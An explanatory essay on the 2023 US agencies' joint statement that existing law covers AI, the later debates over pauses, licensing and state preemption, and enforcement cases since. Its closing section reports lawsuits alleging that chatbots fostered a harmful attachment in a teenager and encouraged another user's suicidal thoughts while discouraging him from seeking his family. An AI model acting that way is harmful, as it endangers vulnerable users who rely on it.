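# "No AI exemption": the 2023 joint statement that existing law already covers AI

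## What the four agencies said in April 2023

On 25 April 2023, the heads of four US enforcement agencies issued a three-page joint statement saying that the laws their agencies already enforce cover conduct involving artificial intelligence. The agencies were the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lending and other consumer finance; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination; and the Civil Rights Division of the Justice Department. Their heads presented the statement at an online press event. The phrase "no AI exemption", which summarizes their position, comes from Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC.

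A month earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause on training the largest AI models. European lawmakers were negotiating new rules for AI, and some people wanted similar laws in the United States. O'Brien (2023), in *FTC Chair Lina Khan says she will ‘not hesitate to crack down’*, reported for the Associated Press that the officials instead stressed that many of the most harmful AI products might already break existing civil rights and fraud laws. Khan addressed part of her message to the developers of tools such as ChatGPT, but regulators had until then focused mostly on companies that use software to decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. The joint statement covers only this kind of use and does not mention the pause letter.

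### The joint statement

In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues defined "automated systems" broadly, as software and algorithmic processes, including AI, that automate workflows or help people complete tasks or make decisions. The definition covers a twenty-year-old credit-scoring formula as well as a chatbot, so a company gains nothing by arguing that its product is not really AI. The agencies' main claim was that existing legal authorities apply to these systems "just as they apply to other practices". To support it, each agency listed its powers and some work it had already done.

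| Agency | What it enforces | Earlier work it cited |
|---|---|---|
| CFPB | Consumer finance law, including bans on discrimination and on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices | A circular on lenders whose models are too complex to explain |
| Civil Rights Division | Constitutional provisions and statutes against discrimination in education, criminal justice, employment, housing, lending and voting | A court filing arguing that the Fair Housing Act covers algorithmic tenant screening |
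| EEOC | Laws against discrimination by employers, unions and employment agencies | Guidance on hiring software and the Americans with Disabilities Act |
| FTC | The FTC Act and many other consumer and competition rules | A report on AI and online harms; orders to destroy algorithms |

The agencies' point was that the anti-discrimination and consumer statutes behind this list apply to AI, even though Congress wrote none of them with AI in mind. The FTC went furthest, repeating warnings that a company may violate the FTC Act if it uses automated tools with discriminatory impacts, makes claims about AI that it cannot substantiate, or deploys AI before taking steps to assess and reduce the risks. The FTC also noted that it had used an unusual remedy in settlements with a photo app developer and the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, requiring them to delete algorithms or other products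 built from data they should never have collected.

The rest of the document explains how software can come to discriminate. Chopra and colleagues named three sources:

- **Data.** A dataset may leave some groups out, carry over past bias or contain plain errors. A system may also pick up on facts that correlate with race, sex or another protected trait, even when nobody has given it the trait itself.
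- **Opacity.** Many systems are "black boxes" whose workings are unclear to most people and sometimes to their own developers, so it is hard for anyone to tell whether they are fair.
- **Design and use.** Developers may not know where their customers will put a tool to work, or may build it on mistaken assumptions about its users or about the procedure it replaces.

These are causes, not legal tests. An employer breaks the law when decisions based on an unbalanced dataset discriminate in a way that a statute forbids, not merely by owning the dataset.

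### Khan's sentence

The best-known line of the day, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", comes from Khan's quote in the FTC press release announcing the joint statement, not from the statement itself. In the rest of the sentence, she promised that the FTC would vigorously enforce the law against unfair or deceptive practices and unfair methods of competition. Those terms come from the FTC's own statute, so she was adding a commitment about her agency's field to the general remark. O'Brien reports that she also said the short version aloud at the press event.

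Rohit Chopra, who directed the CFPB, made a similar but narrower claim. ACA International (2023), a trade association for debt collectors, quoted him as saying there was "no exemption in our nation's civil rights laws for new technologies" that discriminate unlawfully. Khan's wording stayed in use longer. She repeated it at an FTC event that October, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, and the FTC (2025) used it again in a January 2025 post to explain why firms deploying AI must obey consumer protection and competition law. A group of state attorneys general has since made the same case in a joint statement, according to CLEAR's *US attorneys general*.

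### The law the agencies had in mind

Khan's pledge rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Holland & Knight's *The FTC Is Regulating AI* (2023) explains that unfair methods of competition include anything that would violate the main antitrust statutes, the Sherman and Clayton Acts. Section 5 covers most of the economy but leaves out banks, federal credit unions, airlines and some other businesses with their own regulators.

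The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a letter to Congress. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or of a reasonable member of the target group if the seller aims at one, such as children or the terminally ill. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC need not show that anyone was actually misled. If a company advertises its hiring software as free of bias and the software is biased, the FTC presumes that the claim matters to buyers because it is express, and the remaining question is whether it is likely to mislead them.

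Unfairness needs no false statement. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it passes a test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994, following a policy the FTC had set out in 1980:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Usually this means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety can count. Trivial or speculative harm does not. A small harm to very many people can be enough, and so can a significant risk of concrete harm.
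2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves. A tenant who never learns that software scored her application has no way to steer clear of it.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury. The FTC looks at net effects here, and it also counts what a remedy would cost society, including weaker incentives to innovate.

The statute lets the FTC treat established public policy as evidence of unfairness, but not as the primary basis for finding it. The FTC therefore cannot condemn a discriminatory algorithm as unfair simply because the country has a policy against discrimination; it has to show the injury. Enforcement also takes time. The FTC issues a complaint, holds a hearing and may then order the company to stop, which the company can challenge in a court of appeals. Civil penalties under Section 5 generally apply only after someone breaks a final order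 or knowingly violates an FTC rule.

Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on protected groups, without proof of intent. For example, an employer's software might mark down applicants with gaps in their work history. It could then reject far more women than men, because more women have taken time off to raise children, even though no one at the firm wished to exclude them. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, rejected applicants can use that difference as evidence of discrimination, and the employer must then show that the criterion is related to the job and necessary to the business. The doctrine suits automated systems well because a model has no motive for a court to examine and its owner may not know which patterns it has learned.

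### A lender that cannot explain its own refusal

The clearest example in the agencies' material concerns credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns someone down to state its specific reasons. In 2022 the CFPB addressed what happens when the lender does not know those reasons.

A lender might feed several hundred facts about each applicant into a machine learning model and refuse someone a loan because the model gives her too high a risk score. She is entitled to the principal reasons for the refusal. The lender cannot write that she failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score, because both answers are too vague under the regulation. It also cannot tick the nearest box on a sample form if that box does not describe what the model used. If the age of her car weighed heavily, the lender must list that in the notice, even if it seems odd, but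 need not explain why it counted against her.

The lender might use a second program to estimate which inputs drove the score. According to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), such explanations only approximate the model, and the lender must still be able to check that the approximation is accurate. This may be impossible with the least interpretable models. The CFPB therefore concluded that complexity is no defense and that a lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons.

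So a 1970s law that doesn't mention AI can restrict which models a company may use. It applies even if no one has proved bias. The duty to explain is meant to deter discrimination and to let applicants correct mistakes about themselves. The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), but the duty to give reasons is in the statute, which an agency cannot repeal by withdrawing its guidance.

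### Legal status, and the 2024 statement

The joint statement is likewise guidance rather than law. In a note at its foot, Chopra and colleagues describe it as informational. It is not final agency action, which is a decision that settles an agency's position, has legal consequences, and that a court can normally review. It has no immediate and direct legal effect, creates no new rights or obligations, and is not enforceable, so nobody can sue a company for breaching it. Any force it had came from the statutes it described and the agencies' willingness to use them, and that willingness can change with an election.

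A year later, the Justice Department announced that the Departments of Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Housing and Urban Development, and Labor had joined the group, along with the Consumer Protection Branch of its own Civil Division. Ten officials signed the 2024 statement. The EEOC's copy, *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), is dated 3 April, while JD Supra, a legal news site, gives the date as 4 April. The definition, the three sources of discrimination and the note on legal status are unchanged from 2023.

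The EEOC copy mostly adds a longer list of agency work, including guidance on how hiring software can produce disparate impact under Title VII. It also lists standards that the CFPB and five other regulators had proposed for models that estimate house prices, and a rule that Health and Human Services had issued on the transparency of algorithms in electronic health records. The agencies were telling companies that existing law applied while they wrote new regulations under it, and they evidently saw no conflict between the two.

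### Three claims, of which the agencies made one

Much of the later argument over Khan's sentence comes from reading more into it than she said. The applicability claim is that existing law governs conduct involving AI as it governs other conduct. The priority claim is that enforcing existing law should come before writing new law for AI. The sufficiency claim is that existing law makes new law for AI unnecessary. Many people accept the first claim and reject the other two. The Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that officials, advocates, academics and companies broadly agreed on using existing law where possible, but that policymakers disagreed sharply about whether new legislation was necessary.

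In the joint statement, the agencies say that existing law applies to AI and pledge to enforce it. They do not advise Congress on what to do first or say that the existing statutes are adequate. Five months earlier, Upturn (2022), an advocacy group that works on technology and civil rights, had argued that civil rights laws often miss some of the companies involved in a discriminatory decision, do not cover many harms, and do not require firms to take comprehensive steps to measure and correct bias. This does not contradict the agencies, because a law can apply fully to AI and still have the gaps it had before.

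Khan's *New York Times* article of 3 May 2023 was titled "We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How", but it is largely about enforcement. New AI tools "are not exempt from existing rules", she wrote in a passage quoted in The Hill's *FTC chair says agency watching for ‘unfair or deceptive’ AI use*, and the FTC would enforce its laws "even in this new market". The law firm Epstein Becker Green read the article as a list of ways the FTC could act under statutes it already had. A critic writing in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly* complained of having missed the "here's how" part.

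On competition, Khan comes close to the sufficiency claim. Bove (2023), in *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*, summarizes her argument that a handful of firms control the data, cloud services and computing power AI developers need, and that old antitrust law has dealt with such firms before. Her examples were IBM, which began selling software separately from its machines under pressure from a suit filed in 1969, and AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in a 1982 settlement. Her confidence here is limited to antitrust law and competition problems, and the cases she cited ran for years; the IBM suit lasted thirteen. For AI in general, she said a good outcome depended on whether "we make the right policy choices", and she did not say that Congress had already made them.

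## The case for enforcing existing law before or instead of making new law

The idea that existing law already covers AI appealed to two groups that agreed on little else. Researchers and advocates concerned with discrimination, surveillance and labor wanted regulators to act immediately against the companies selling AI. Free-market groups wanted to stop Congress from creating licenses, agencies or moratoriums. Both groups formed their positions in spring 2023, in reaction to the call for a pause on AI training and the joint statement a month later.

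### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The signatories also asked for lasting changes, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, independent audits and liability for harm that AI causes. By early May 2023, the letter had 27,565 signatures.

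The first footnote of the open letter calling for a pause on AI development cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the dangers they put first were the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

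They objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" partly because it obscures responsibility. If people see the software as the actor, they overlook the company that chose to build and sell it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote, in a passage that Axbom (2023) reproduced. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to a race with a fixed outcome, since companies were choosing to compete for profit.

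The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media. The Future of Life Institute denied neglecting present harms, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes its list of them, which includes discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power. Much of the quarrel was therefore over what to do first. According to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan complained that the letter proposed nothing against misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work or security failures in current products. That is a fair criticism of the pause, but less so of the whole letter, which also proposed audits and liability.

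Bender returned to the subject with Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in Scientific American's February 2024 issue. They pointed to wrongful arrests, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. Several of these wrongs, such as housing discrimination and wage theft, were illegal long before anyone used AI to commit them, though the article did not cite Khan. Bender and Hanna urged policymakers to study such harms and disregard warnings of extinction, which they blamed on company hype and weak research.

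Bender and Hanna also held that language models cannot reason, a claim that later models have made outdated. Their case for acting on present harms still holds, because a biased tenant-screening program hurts tenants whatever other models can do. Their advice to disregard more distant dangers is weaker, because it depended partly on a low estimate of what the technology could become.

### Enforcement as the shortest route

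The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, turned this concern with present harms into a plan for regulators. In interviews quoted by the institute, its managing director, Sarah Myers West, said the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" and called starting with laws already on the books "the more straightforward path". She and her colleague Amba Kak, who had both worked at the FTC, argued in their 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that the agency could police generative AI under its consumer protection and antitrust powers without waiting for Congress.

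The main attraction of enforcing existing law was speed. Congress may take years to pass a new law, and the companies it means to regulate can lobby over every clause. An agency can open an investigation immediately under a statute it already enforces. It can also use severe remedies, such as the orders to delete algorithms that the FTC had already obtained.

The fullest statement of this view is *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), by the AI Now Institute and two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The three groups cited the joint statement, repeated Khan's line that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", and called swift enforcement "a critical first step". They wanted agencies to enforce civil rights, consumer and competition law, and to intervene in private lawsuits that would settle who is liable for what a chatbot writes.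 They also accused industry leaders of stalling, for example by asking Congress to create a new agency.

The groups also asked for a lot of new law. Their second principle was a set of bright-line rules, or flat prohibitions that are easy to enforce. These would ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring, and fully automated hiring and firing, and would stop the dominant cloud companies from owning large commercial AI businesses. The third principle would put the burden on companies to show, before release and throughout a product's life, that it was not harmful.

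The groups looked to drug regulation as a model. Drug companies must test a medicine in stages, and only about one in ten of the medicines that enter clinical trials reaches the market. The groups stopped short of calling for an FDA for AI, but they wanted strong requirements before deployment, a public federal database of safety documents and yearly independent audits afterward. Ben Winters of EPIC, who helped write the framework, told CyberScoop that companies should have to prove their products safe "rather than being able to just deploy widely". These critics wanted enforcement first because it was available sooner, but they said it would not be enough.

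### The argument against licenses and new agencies

Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, made a similar point for the opposite purpose. In April 2023, shortly before the joint statement, he set out his case against the pause on the blog Technology Liberation Front, quoting an essay he had written with Brent Orrell and Chris Messerole. The three argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, the power to recall defective products and rules for particular industries "already govern algorithmic systems". Many new uses of AI would take years to reach the market, giving courts and agencies time to respond. Thierer also endorsed a Bloomberg editorial's objection that no one can be fully confident a technology will have only good effects, so requiring such confidence in advance would mean stagnation.

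Thierer and his co-authors accepted that the law might need to change. They expected courts and regulators to develop new tools "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". On this view, existing law comes first, and someone must show a real problem before lawmakers write a new rule.

The joint statement gave this position official support. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified at a Senate hearing where a license to build AI products was among the leading proposals. The same week, Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for limited government, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI*. The group disputed the premise that AI was a "wild west", cited the four agencies' pledge as proof, and argued that agencies should enforce existing law before Congress added more.

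By itself, that supports waiting, but Americans for Prosperity wanted Congress to reject licensing outright, and it had other reasons. It argued that a licensing authority could threaten to withhold permission from companies whose products carry unpopular political views. It also argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on small firms, which is why it thought an established company like OpenAI could afford to favor licensing. These arguments would hold even if existing law had large gaps. The ethics critics were similarly suspicious of industry leaders who ask for a new regulator, although AI Now and its partners concluded that the rules should be stricter.

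*A Bug in the Logic*, posted the same month on the site of the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, used the agencies' words to question the need for new policies. The Biden administration had asked workers to describe how AI affected them at work so that it could develop such policies. The writer objected that the administration "had already conceded that AI tools were covered by existing law" and had issued guidance under it, so there seemed to be no gap to fill. The writer also complained that the administration cited only a handful of general-interest articles, some more than seven years old, and that none established discriminatory effects.

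The word "conceded" recasts a threat of enforcement as an admission that existing law has no gaps. The complaint about evidence is stronger, because to answer it, reformers must name a harm that current law fails to prevent. One of the writer's own examples, New York City's law on AI selection tools, suggests how they might do so. It requires employers to tell applicants about the tools and to have the tools audited for bias every year. Title VII forbids discriminatory results but imposes no such routine duties, and applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to sue.

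Some skeptics of regulation drew a different conclusion. In a February 2024 talk for TechFreedom, a technology policy group, Jung (2024) repeated Khan's line and said the FTC's powers apply to AI, "period". Jung also said that the FTC was not the "Artificial Intelligence" Commission, and called the creation of a new agency "the next big debate".

### Where applicability turns into sufficiency

Put together from these sources, the argument runs as follows:

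1. AI harms people through the acts of identifiable people and companies.
2. Existing law forbids those harms.
3. Agencies and courts can enforce that law.
4. A pause or a new regime for AI is therefore unnecessary.

Existing law is sufficient only if it forbids all the harms worth preventing and enforcers can act well enough and soon enough. The joint statement supports the weaker claim that existing law applies to AI, since it forbids some of these harms and the agencies intended to act on them, but this does not establish that existing law is sufficient.

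AI Now and its partners accept the first premise. They doubt that the third is true at the scale required, because relying on existing law leaves "under-resourced enforcement agencies or afflicted users" to prove harm after a company has released its product. Thierer answers that lawmakers learn which rules they need by watching what goes wrong. The disagreement therefore depends on how much harm waiting would allow. A rejected job applicant can sometimes win compensation later, but harms too large to compensate are central to the case for new law on frontier models.

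One of the first two premises can also hold without the other. A harm may come from an identifiable user while the company that built the tool has broken no law. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican FTC commissioner who later became the agency's chair, made this point in a case against Rytr, which sold a set of more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that drafted customer reviews. For $29 a month, a subscriber could enter a few keywords and generate unlimited reviews, with details unrelated to those keywords. The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception.

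That doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labeled its garments as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that courts had generally limited such liability to products that are deceptive in themselves or useful only for deception, and to false marketing material that others pass along. Rytr's tool could also help an honest customer write a first draft. The FTC alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use, but did not identify any review that anyone had published.

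On Ferguson's reading, the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses breaks Section 5 only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. Otherwise, he wrote, the makers of pencils and word processors would be lawbreakers too. This is a reasonable limit on a broad statute, and it is consistent with the claim that existing law covers AI, since it treats AI like any other product. But applying the law equally to AI may then leave the builder of a general-purpose model not liable for much of what its customers do. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement called for these builders to be held accountable.

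Ferguson's view of new law varies with the subject. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) objected to an FTC report's criticism of how social media companies used AI and to its call for larger AI safety departments. He responded to the report's warning that targeted advertising might involve discrimination or invade privacy by saying that existing discrimination and tort laws "can and should be used to resist it". But he called the collection of personal data "largely unregulated" and asked Congress to give parents new control over their children's accounts. *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Ferguson, by then chair, told lawmakers the FTC would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but should not become a regulator for the whole technology.

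### A complaint that used existing law to seek a halt

Thierer and the ethics critics both presented existing law as an alternative to a pause. An advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), had already tried to use existing law to get something close to a pause. On 30 March 2023, the day before the "Stochastic Parrots" reply, it asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI under Section 5. CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, had also signed the pause letter.

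CAIDP's *In the matter of OpenAI, Inc* (2023) urged the FTC to "halt further commercial deployment of GPT" by OpenAI. It also asked for independent assessment before any future release, a public system for reporting incidents and a new rule setting baseline standards for generative AI. CAIDP described the experts' call for a suspension as "precisely the focus of this Complaint", but its own request differed from theirs in almost every practical respect.

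| | Pause letter | CAIDP complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Who would stop | All AI laboratories | OpenAI |
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Further commercial deployment of GPT |
| For how long | At least six months | Until OpenAI complied with FTC guidance on AI |
| On what authority | Voluntary agreement, or else a government moratorium | Section 5 of the FTC Act |

CAIDP's press release announcing the filing gives the length of the halt. Most of the evidence came from OpenAI. In a document on GPT-4's safety, the company had acknowledged that the model could reproduce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations" and that its safeguards were limited and brittle. It had also reported that expert forecasters thought a further six-month delay would ease the race among developers. CAIDP argued that no company in another market could sell a product with so many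 known risks and then disclaim responsibility in its usage policy.

The legal case was harder to make than the factual one. CAIDP relied heavily on FTC guidance that AI should be transparent, explainable and fair, but such guidance does not bind companies. It also took international AI principles endorsed by the United States to be "established public policies" under the FTC Act. Such policies are only supporting evidence, so the FTC would still have had to meet the Act's tests for deception or unfairness. CAIDP accepted that existential risk fell outside the FTC's authority.

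Even so, the complaint shows that enforcing existing law can include stopping an AI product. If the FTC can prove its case, it may order a company to stop a practice, which could include selling a model. The complaint offered no way to stop every laboratory from training models that no consumer had yet used. CAIDP did not think existing law was enough, either. It quoted its research director, Merve Hickok, who had told a House committee that month that the country lacked "the laws that we need".

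### When the principle becomes a limit on states

From 2025 the argument moved to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Both the House and Senate versions of that year's Republican budget bill contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate removed the ban in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026, a White House framework again proposed that Congress preempt state AI laws.

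Supporters of preemption can argue that companies would remain accountable under the law that binds everyone. Mushahwar, Wagner and Kaletka (2026), in *The Trump AI National Policy Framework*, told business clients that the framework "redirects" accountability, because the FTC, industry regulators and private plaintiffs could all still act. The House's 2025 text had a similar safeguard for generally applicable laws, which bind people whatever technology they use. It spared a requirement in such a law if the requirement applied in the same way to comparable systems without AI.

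A preemption law that spares only general state law keeps the joint statement's principle that AI gets no special exemption from general law, but it also bars states from making special rules for AI. Suppose a state already forbids insurers to deny valid claims in bad faith. It could still apply that law to an insurer that uses AI. But if the state found that AI had exposed a gap in the law, because patients could not tell why software had refused their claims, it might require a doctor to review every refusal made by AI. That new rule would single out AI and could be void.

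The joint statement defined "automated system" broadly, which kept companies from escaping the law by denying that their product was AI. A broad definition has the opposite effect in the moratorium, whose purpose is to displace state law, because people lose state protections for each additional system it covers. The Economic Policy Institute's *How banning state regulation of AI harms workers* (2025) criticized the moratorium's definition as extremely broad.

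Many state laws were at stake. Kak and Myers-West, defending the states against the moratorium, counted laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography in two-thirds of states and laws on deceptive AI election material in half. At least eleven states had introduced bills on insurers that use AI to deny claims. They saw these measures as targeted, easily administered responses to harms that constituents had already suffered. Thierer had asked for something close to this in 2023, when he wanted new tools to follow actual problems. Robert Weissman's group, Public Citizen, took the same side in Congress in December 2025, when Branch (2025) testified that the absence of early guardrails "multiplies harms" instead of speeding progress.

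EPIC pointed out that the White House framework could not displace any law by itself, because only Congress could enact it. The administration also sought to use the existing statute, by having the FTC issue a policy statement that Section 5 already preempts certain state AI laws. TechFreedom (2026) objected that states were being asked to give up their laws based on a document that did not bind them. It cited a court's description of the FTC Act's long "cooperative relationship with state laws" and quoted Ferguson's own complaint that agencies go too far when they use supposedly nonbinding policy statements to announce rules.

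## What enforcement of existing law has done since 2023

The argument for enforcing existing law before passing new laws assumes that someone will enforce it. Since April 2023, the FTC, the EEOC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs have all brought cases involving AI. Most of the FTC's cases are about false advertising, so they are weak evidence of whether the law can deal with harm that AI itself causes. Fewer cases involve shoppers wrongly accused, applicants turned away or users who died, and most of the money and promises in those cases came from settlements rather than court rulings.

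### False claims about AI products

In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and Khan again said there was no AI exemption. Four concerned what companies had promised buyers, and the fifth was the case against Rytr, the review-writing tool. Two more advertising cases, against Workado and Air AI, followed after Ferguson became chair. The FTC relied on Section 5's ban on deception, and in the Air AI case it also relied on its rules for telemarketing and for selling business opportunities.

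| Company | Claim the FTC challenged | Outcome | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | Final order, early 2025 | $193,000 to be paid |
| Ascend Ecom | AI tools would earn buyers thousands of dollars a month from online stores | Court halted the business and put it under a receiver | Buyers lost at least $25 million |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | Buyers of its "AI-powered" stores could make $10,000 a month | Court halted the business and put it under a receiver | Buyers paid up to $35,000 for a store |
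| FBA Machine | Stores using AI software would bring guaranteed income | Court halted the business and put it under a receiver | Buyers lost more than $15.9 million |
| Workado | Its detector spotted AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Final order, August 2025 | No payment |
| Air AI | Buyers would earn large sums and could get refunds | Proposed order, March 2026 | $18 million judgment, of which $50,000 to be paid |

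AI played little part in the three online-store cases. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Rolls Out Targeted AI Enforcement* calls them fairly standard money-making schemes, and Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* says FTC staff described them as "oldies but not-so-goodies". All three ended in bans by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*.

The other cases were more about what the software could do. The FTC said DoNotPay had not tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check. Workado had trained its detector on academic writing but sold it for text of all kinds. Independent testers found it right 53% of the time on general text, barely better than chance. An FTC order now requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, and the agency can seek up to $53,088 for each violation.

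Buyers of AI products have roughly the same protection against false advertising as buyers of diet pills, and it can come too late to return their money. The FTC sued Air AI in August 2025 over deception that it dates to at least February 2023, and settled for less than 0.3% of the judgment because the operators could not pay more. Laws against false advertising also do little for people who never bought the product, such as a tenant whose landlord uses an AI product to screen her.

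### Rite Aid and Rytr

The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid is better evidence that existing law can deal with harm done by AI. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it had previously suspected of shoplifting. According to the FTC, the company collected tens of thousands of images, many of them poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and even news stories. The system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes matching customers to people whose alleged offenses had taken place thousands of miles away. Employees acting on these matches followed customers, searched them, called the police or accused them of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black or Asian neighborhoods than in mostly White ones.

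The FTC charged Rite Aid with unfairness, alleging that it failed to test its facial recognition system before using it, track errors afterward and train employees properly. The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and requires it to delete the system's images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid must also tell people when it enrolls them in any other biometric system and answer their complaints in writing.

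The FTC imposed these duties on one company, three years after the company had stopped the practice and while it was in bankruptcy. The announced terms include no payment to the shoppers. Other retailers can take the complaint as a warning, but the order does not bind them. Critics of the AI industry want Congress to impose much the same duties on every company.

An agency can easily undo such a result, as the FTC did with Rytr. The FTC's final order of December 2024 barred the company for 20 years from selling any service that generates reviews. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC, now under Ferguson, voted 2-0 to set the Rytr order aside, concluding that the facts in its complaint did not amount to a violation. Inside Privacy's *FTC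 Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that the commissioners rejected both original theories, that Rytr had supplied the means of deception and that selling the tool was unfair. On unfairness, they added that consumers benefit from new tools.

The FTC's 2025 reversal in the Rytr case may well reflect the better reading of Section 5, for the reasons Ferguson gave in his dissent. But the statute and the alleged facts were the same as in 2024, and only the commissioners and the administration's policy had changed. Because Rytr settled in 2024 and agreed to the reversal in 2025, no court decided which reading was right.

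### Hiring and housing

In August 2023 iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a case the EEOC had brought under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The agency said the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, shutting out more than 200 qualified applicants. One of them discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview offer. The case was legally simple because someone had written the age limits into the software, so the EEOC did not need to show how a model had learned to discriminate.

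Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was among the plaintiffs who sued SafeRent, whose software scores rental applicants for landlords. She had years of on-time payments and a housing voucher, through which the government pays much of a tenant's rent, but a landlord turned her down because of her score. The plaintiffs argued that SafeRent weighed credit history heavily and ignored vouchers, and that this hurt Black and Hispanic applicants most. The joint statement had cited the Justice Department's filing in this case.

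In November 2024 a federal judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in a lawsuit against SafeRent under the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and Massachusetts law. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing, but for five years it may not score applicants who have housing vouchers unless an outside expert has validated the score for fairness.

*Mobley v. Workday* could affect far more people. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that use Workday's hiring software and got none. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the anti-discrimination statutes could cover Workday as the employers' agent if they had given it the job of screening applicants. In May 2025, she let the age claim go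 forward on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. She had not yet decided whether the software discriminated. The 2024 ruling matters because Upturn had complained in 2022 that civil rights law often fails to cover the companies that supply the tools.

### Chatbots and the deaths of users

Families of people who died by suicide have sued chatbot companies under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. She said the company had designed a product that drew him into an intense and harmful attachment. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued,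 agreed to settle her case and several others without disclosing the terms.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025. They say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death and said he had used the product in ways its terms forbid. Seven more suits against the company followed that November.

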